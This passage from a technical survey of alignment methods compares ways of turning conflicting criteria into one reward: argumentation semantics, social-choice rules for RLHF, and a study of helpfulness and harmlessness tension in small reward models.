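Some rubrics combine weights with priorities. Yu and colleagues use a gate that sets the reward to zero when an answer fails an essential criterion, whether the failure is trivial or serious. If every sampled answer fails, all of them get zero and GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safe agents, is less strict. Violating a non-negotiable criterion earns a penalty score on one dimension of behaviour, but the final reward averages the dimensions, so good scores on the others can compensate.

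### From several verdicts to one number

In an argumentation framework, a developer can handle the exception by letting the argument that the daughter's number is public attack the privacy objection. If no such argument resolves the conflict, the case for helping and the case for privacy attack each other and neither defeats the other, as in the Nixon diamond. The framework then has two preferred extensions, each favouring a different reply, but reinforcement learning requires a single numerical reward for each reply.

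One way to get a single verdict is to rank all the arguments in one order and let only higher-ranked arguments attack lower-ranked ones. The attacks then can't form a circle. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (2018) reports that a framework without circles has only one extension under all the usual definitions. The program can reward the reply that this extension supports. But the verdict is all or nothing, and a trivial breach again defeats a large benefit unless someone has written the exception. Horty's priorities in GRACE can stay incomplete because they only limit what the policy may do and need not produce a reward.

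Another way is to count, so that a reply's reward could be the share of preferred extensions that accept it, which is one half for each reply here. Suppose there are two possible refusals, one polite and one brief, and each of the three replies excludes the others. There are then three preferred extensions, and the disclosing reply's share falls to a third, although nobody has offered a new reason against it.

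AJAR's judges count arguments, which raises the question of whether the number of objections or their quality matters more. *A Comparative Study of Ranking-based Semantics for Abstract Argumentation* (2016) defines a principle for each. Under cardinality precedence, the argument with more attackers is weaker, while under quality precedence, the argument with the strongest attacker is weaker. The principles give opposite answers when one argument has a single strong attacker and another has two weak ones, so no formula can always satisfy both. *Some Supplementaries to The Counting Semantics for Abstract Argumentation* (2015) treats them as alternatives for the designer to choose between.

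DF-QuAD falls between the two principles. Two attackers at 0.5 do slightly less damage to a neutral claim than one at 0.8, and two at 0.6 do slightly more. A gradual semantics always produces a number for a graph without cycles, but the number doesn't show whether there were several defensible positions. *Extension-ranking Semantics for Abstract Argumentation* (2025) notes this limitation for rankings of arguments in general. For example, a claim with a base score of 0.5 ends at 0.5 whether it has no arguments or has a supporter and an attacker that both have a strength of 0.9.

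### Two formulas, different verdicts

Designers who choose a gradual semantics still have to choose the formula. Quadratic energy subtracts the total strength of the attackers from that of the supporters. If the result is E and the claim's base score is b, the final strength is

b + (1 − b) × E² / (1 + E²) when E is positive

b − b × E² / (1 + E²) when E is zero or negative

Suppose a neutral claim, with a base score of 0.5, has one supporter at 0.6. DF-QuAD raises its score to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80. Quadratic energy replaces the 0.6 with E² / (1 + E²), where E is 0.6. That gives 0.36 / 1.36, or about 0.26, so the score rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.26 = 0.63. Freedman and colleagues use a threshold of two thirds, so the claim counts as true under DF-QuAD but uncertain under quadratic energy.

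| Arguments about a neutral claim | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|
| One supporter at 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| One attacker at 0.9, supporters at 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| One attacker at 1, five supporters at 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.85 |

The example in the middle row comes from *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026). With a lower threshold of one third, the claim is false under DF-QuAD and uncertain under quadratic energy.

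The bottom row resembles the privacy case, with a full-strength objection and five moderate arguments for disclosure. If the refusal stays at 0.5, it narrowly wins under DF-QuAD and clearly loses under quadratic energy. Combined support can't exceed 1 under DF-QuAD, so a full-strength objection keeps a neutral claim from rising above 0.5, much as a priority would. But if the network rates the objection at 0.95, the disclosing reply reaches 0.51 and wins.

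Alfano and colleagues show that both formulas can behave oddly. Under DF-QuAD, one attacker with a score of 1 lowers a claim with a base score of 1 to 0. Adding a second such attacker and one supporter at 1 returns the claim to 1. Under quadratic energy, two attackers at 1 lower the same claim to 0.2, and so do 102 attackers and 100 supporters at 1, although the two sides are almost even. Their own formulas correct for this by accounting for the size of each side.

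These differences affect decisions. *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* compares the formulas on 30,000 random settings of one small problem, in which a robot must choose between feeding a person slowly or quickly. DF-QuAD and quadratic energy led to the same choice in 81% to 85% of cases, depending on how the base scores were spread.

### Debates and evidence

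In November 2026, Han and colleagues tested both weighing and defeat in decisions by language models. Weighing arguments with DF-QuAD predicted debate outcomes with 78.4% accuracy, compared with 75.4% when grounded semantics was used to defeat arguments in the same set. A language model given the same graph and all its scores reached 75.1%, so calculating the result evidently helped. The gains came mainly where the model's initial estimate was uncertain. When the model's initial confidence was at least 80%, the method corrected 25 errors and introduced 33.

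Defeat did better than weighing at checking facts against retrieved documents, though no method was best on all three collections tested. In the defeat method, a program let more credible evidence attack less credible evidence that contradicted it, then told a language model which items survived. With ten retrieved items, this reached 80.3% on the CONFACT collection, compared with 69.5% for a gradual method, which weighs the evidence, and 78.2% for a language model that just read the documents.

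The comparison does not isolate the effect of the semantics, because the formula gave the verdict in the gradual method, while a language model that could see all the evidence decided in the other. The grounded extension also excluded nothing in 73% to 94% of cases, depending on the collection. One reason may be that equally credible items do not attack each other, so both survive even if they contradict each other.

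Still, the pattern is plausible. If two reports of the same event contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and the better source should prevail. In a debate, however, the considerations can all have some merit. The request for a phone number involves both kinds of conflict. Whether the number is public is a question of fact, while how much privacy matters compared with convenience is a matter of degree.

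### Several people and one robot

The conflicting reasons discussed so far could all belong to one person. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Civit, Andriella and colleagues, 2025) uses gradual argumentation to settle conflicts between people. Its robot guides older adults through frailty tests. When a test goes wrong, the caregiver may want to repeat it while the patient may not. Each person chooses from a list of arguments that the researchers drew up with healthcare professionals and patients. The robot adds what it observes, and the quadratic energy model computes the strength of each option.

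In one example, the caregiver has two reasons for repeating the test: the robot sometimes measures badly, and people deserve a second chance. The patient has one reason against repeating it, a lack of time. Every argument has a base score of 0.5, supports one option and attacks the other. Repeating the test gets a strength of 0.6 and not repeating it gets 0.4. Then the patient loses balance, which activates an argument about the risk of falling. Repeating drops to 0.495 and not repeating rises to 0.505, so the robot decides not to repeat the test.

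If preference labels were averaged, one label for repeating and one against would tie. The labels contain no information about falls, so people would have to judge the new situation afresh, whereas the argument graph responds at once without retraining. However, averaging gives each person one vote, while in the graph the caregiver gained an advantage by offering two reasons. Base scores can correct this, but someone has to set them, and Civit and colleagues warn that giving more weight to caregivers' expertise could override patients' autonomy. They also suggest a safeguard against users who manipulate the result.

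The designers' choices also strongly affected the results. Civit and colleagues tested every combination of arguments with equal base scores. When the caregiver wanted to repeat the test, the robot refused in 83% of combinations, but in only 50% after they removed the arguments about falling. Arguments one step removed from the options had about a tenth of the influence of direct ones. They calculated these results on a hand-built graph, and the percentages do not reflect how often each combination would occur in a clinic.

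The 2026 work on base scores, by some of the same researchers, derives the scores from a user's ranking of the arguments. The user also marks whether each step in the ranking is an ordinary preference or a much stronger one. In the feeding example, a user ranks safety far above relaxation, and relaxation somewhat above enjoyment. If an ordinary step counts as 1 and a much stronger one as 3, safety, relaxation and enjoyment lie at distances of 0, 3 and 4 from the top. Scaling these distances linearly to a range from 0.8 down to 0.2 gives base scores of 0.8, 0.35 and 0.2. With these scores the robot feeds the user slowly, whereas with equal base scores it would have narrowly chosen to go fast.

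A preference label between slow and fast feeding records neither the ranking nor the size of the steps. The designer chooses the range of scores and may also have to choose how much a stronger step counts. These choices sometimes reverse the decision. The experiments used random rankings rather than rankings from people. The method also handles only one user's ranking, so a robot with several users would need a way to combine their rankings.

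### What no way of combining preferences can do

Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) apply it to RLHF in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. With unlimited labels and a reward model that can give any reply any score, Bradley-Terry training ranks replies by Borda count, which is how often each one beats a randomly drawn alternative. Some developers instead replace the labels for each pair with the majority's choice before training. This produces the Copeland rule, which ranks replies by how many others they beat in a majority vote.

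Borda and Copeland can disagree. Suppose 60% of people prefer disclosure to refusal, and developers add a second, clumsier refusal that everyone ranks just below the first. Disclosure beats each refusal 60% of the time. The better refusal beats disclosure 40% of the time and the clumsy refusal every time, an average of 70%. Borda therefore gives the better refusal the highest reward, although most people prefer disclosure. Copeland ranks disclosure first because a majority prefers it to each refusal. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to near-duplicates, but it requires a measure of how similar two replies are.

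Other problems have no complete solution. Three people may rank three replies, from best to worst, as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Any ranking contradicts at least one of these majorities, and *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) notes that a single reward can't capture such preferences. Turning the majorities into attacks doesn't help, because when three arguments attack each other in a circle, the only preferred extension is empty. Nash learning from human feedback trains a policy to mix its replies instead of choosing a single winner. Here the policy would give each reply a third of the time, so the answer a user gets would depend on chance.

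Comparisons also don't show how strongly people feel. If 51% slightly prefer disclosure and 49% would suffer badly from it, their labels look the same as if everyone cared equally. Halpern and colleagues report a lower limit on the resulting loss. Suppose each person compares one pair, values replies between 0 and 1, and chooses according to a Bradley-Terry model with those values multiplied by a factor η. For large η, every rule has some population in which the best policy gives people about η/2 times as much value on average as the one the rule picks. Nash learning attains this limit, while ordinary reward learning can do about twice as badly or worse.

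These limits depend on what people are asked. Under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how the different types of people are distributed. Asking people to give reasons and to say when a preference is much stronger, as the feeding robot does, also provides more information, but it doesn't show whether one person's "much stronger" means as much as another's.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, describe an avoidable failure. They treat principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as voters and prove that Bradley-Terry training can give the higher reward to an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic than the alternative. This can happen because a reward model has to fit all comparisons with one set of parameters. Common comparisons and those between very different answers affect the loss most,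 so the best overall fit may misrank an unusual pair even when every principle agrees on it. The result covers simple linear rewards, polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks of any fixed width above one. It shows that such cases exist but not how often they occur.

Hollender and Kraiczy restore agreement for linear rewards in an idealised setting where the comparisons cover all directions evenly. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) gives an algorithm that reduces the violations. A weighted sum of explicit scores with positive weights rules them out, because an answer that scores better on every criterion must get a higher total.

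### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one network

Ordinary RLHF also has to settle conflicts between principles, but it does so inside the reward model. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) studied this by training 54 small reward models, based on GPT-2 and SmolLM2, on human labels for helpfulness, harmlessness, or both. In one example, where a user asked for an email address, the harmlessness model scored a refusal higher, while the helpfulness and mixed models scored giving the information higher.

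The table shows how often the models gave the right reply the higher reward on four tests.

| Right reply | Trained on harmlessness | Trained on helpfulness | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a dangerous request | 95.8% | 0.2% | 41.6% |
| Refuse an offensive request | 99.0% | 18.7% | 87.0% |
| Refuse a question from the Do Not Answer set | 88.7% | 11.2% | 31.2% |
| Answer a safe request that sounds unsafe | 5.8% | 91.4% | 63.9% |

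The mixed models struck a different balance on each test. They favoured refusal for most offensive requests but for fewer than half of the dangerous ones, a priority that a developer would be unlikely to write down. Of the cases that at least one specialised model got right, the mixed models got 62% right across all the safety tests and 57% on the helpfulness tests.

Tanwar and Atanasova then looked for the neurons that were most active on each kind of data. About half of those linked to helpfulness or harmlessness were linked to both, compared with 30% for neurons picked at random. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10 points on safety tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests. Switching off the neurons linked to only one objective lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

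The researchers also copied activity in the shared neurons from each specialised model into the mixed one. On safety tests, the two sets of copied activity tended to shift the mixed model's accuracy in opposite directions, which suggests that the objectives compete for the same neurons. The effect was close to zero on helpfulness tests. The models were far smaller than those in commercial use, and larger networks may separate the objectives more.

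A developer who wanted these models to protect privacy more would have no single weight to raise. The developer could get one by training separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness and combining their scores with a written rule, but would then have to decide whether to add the scores or give one priority over the other.
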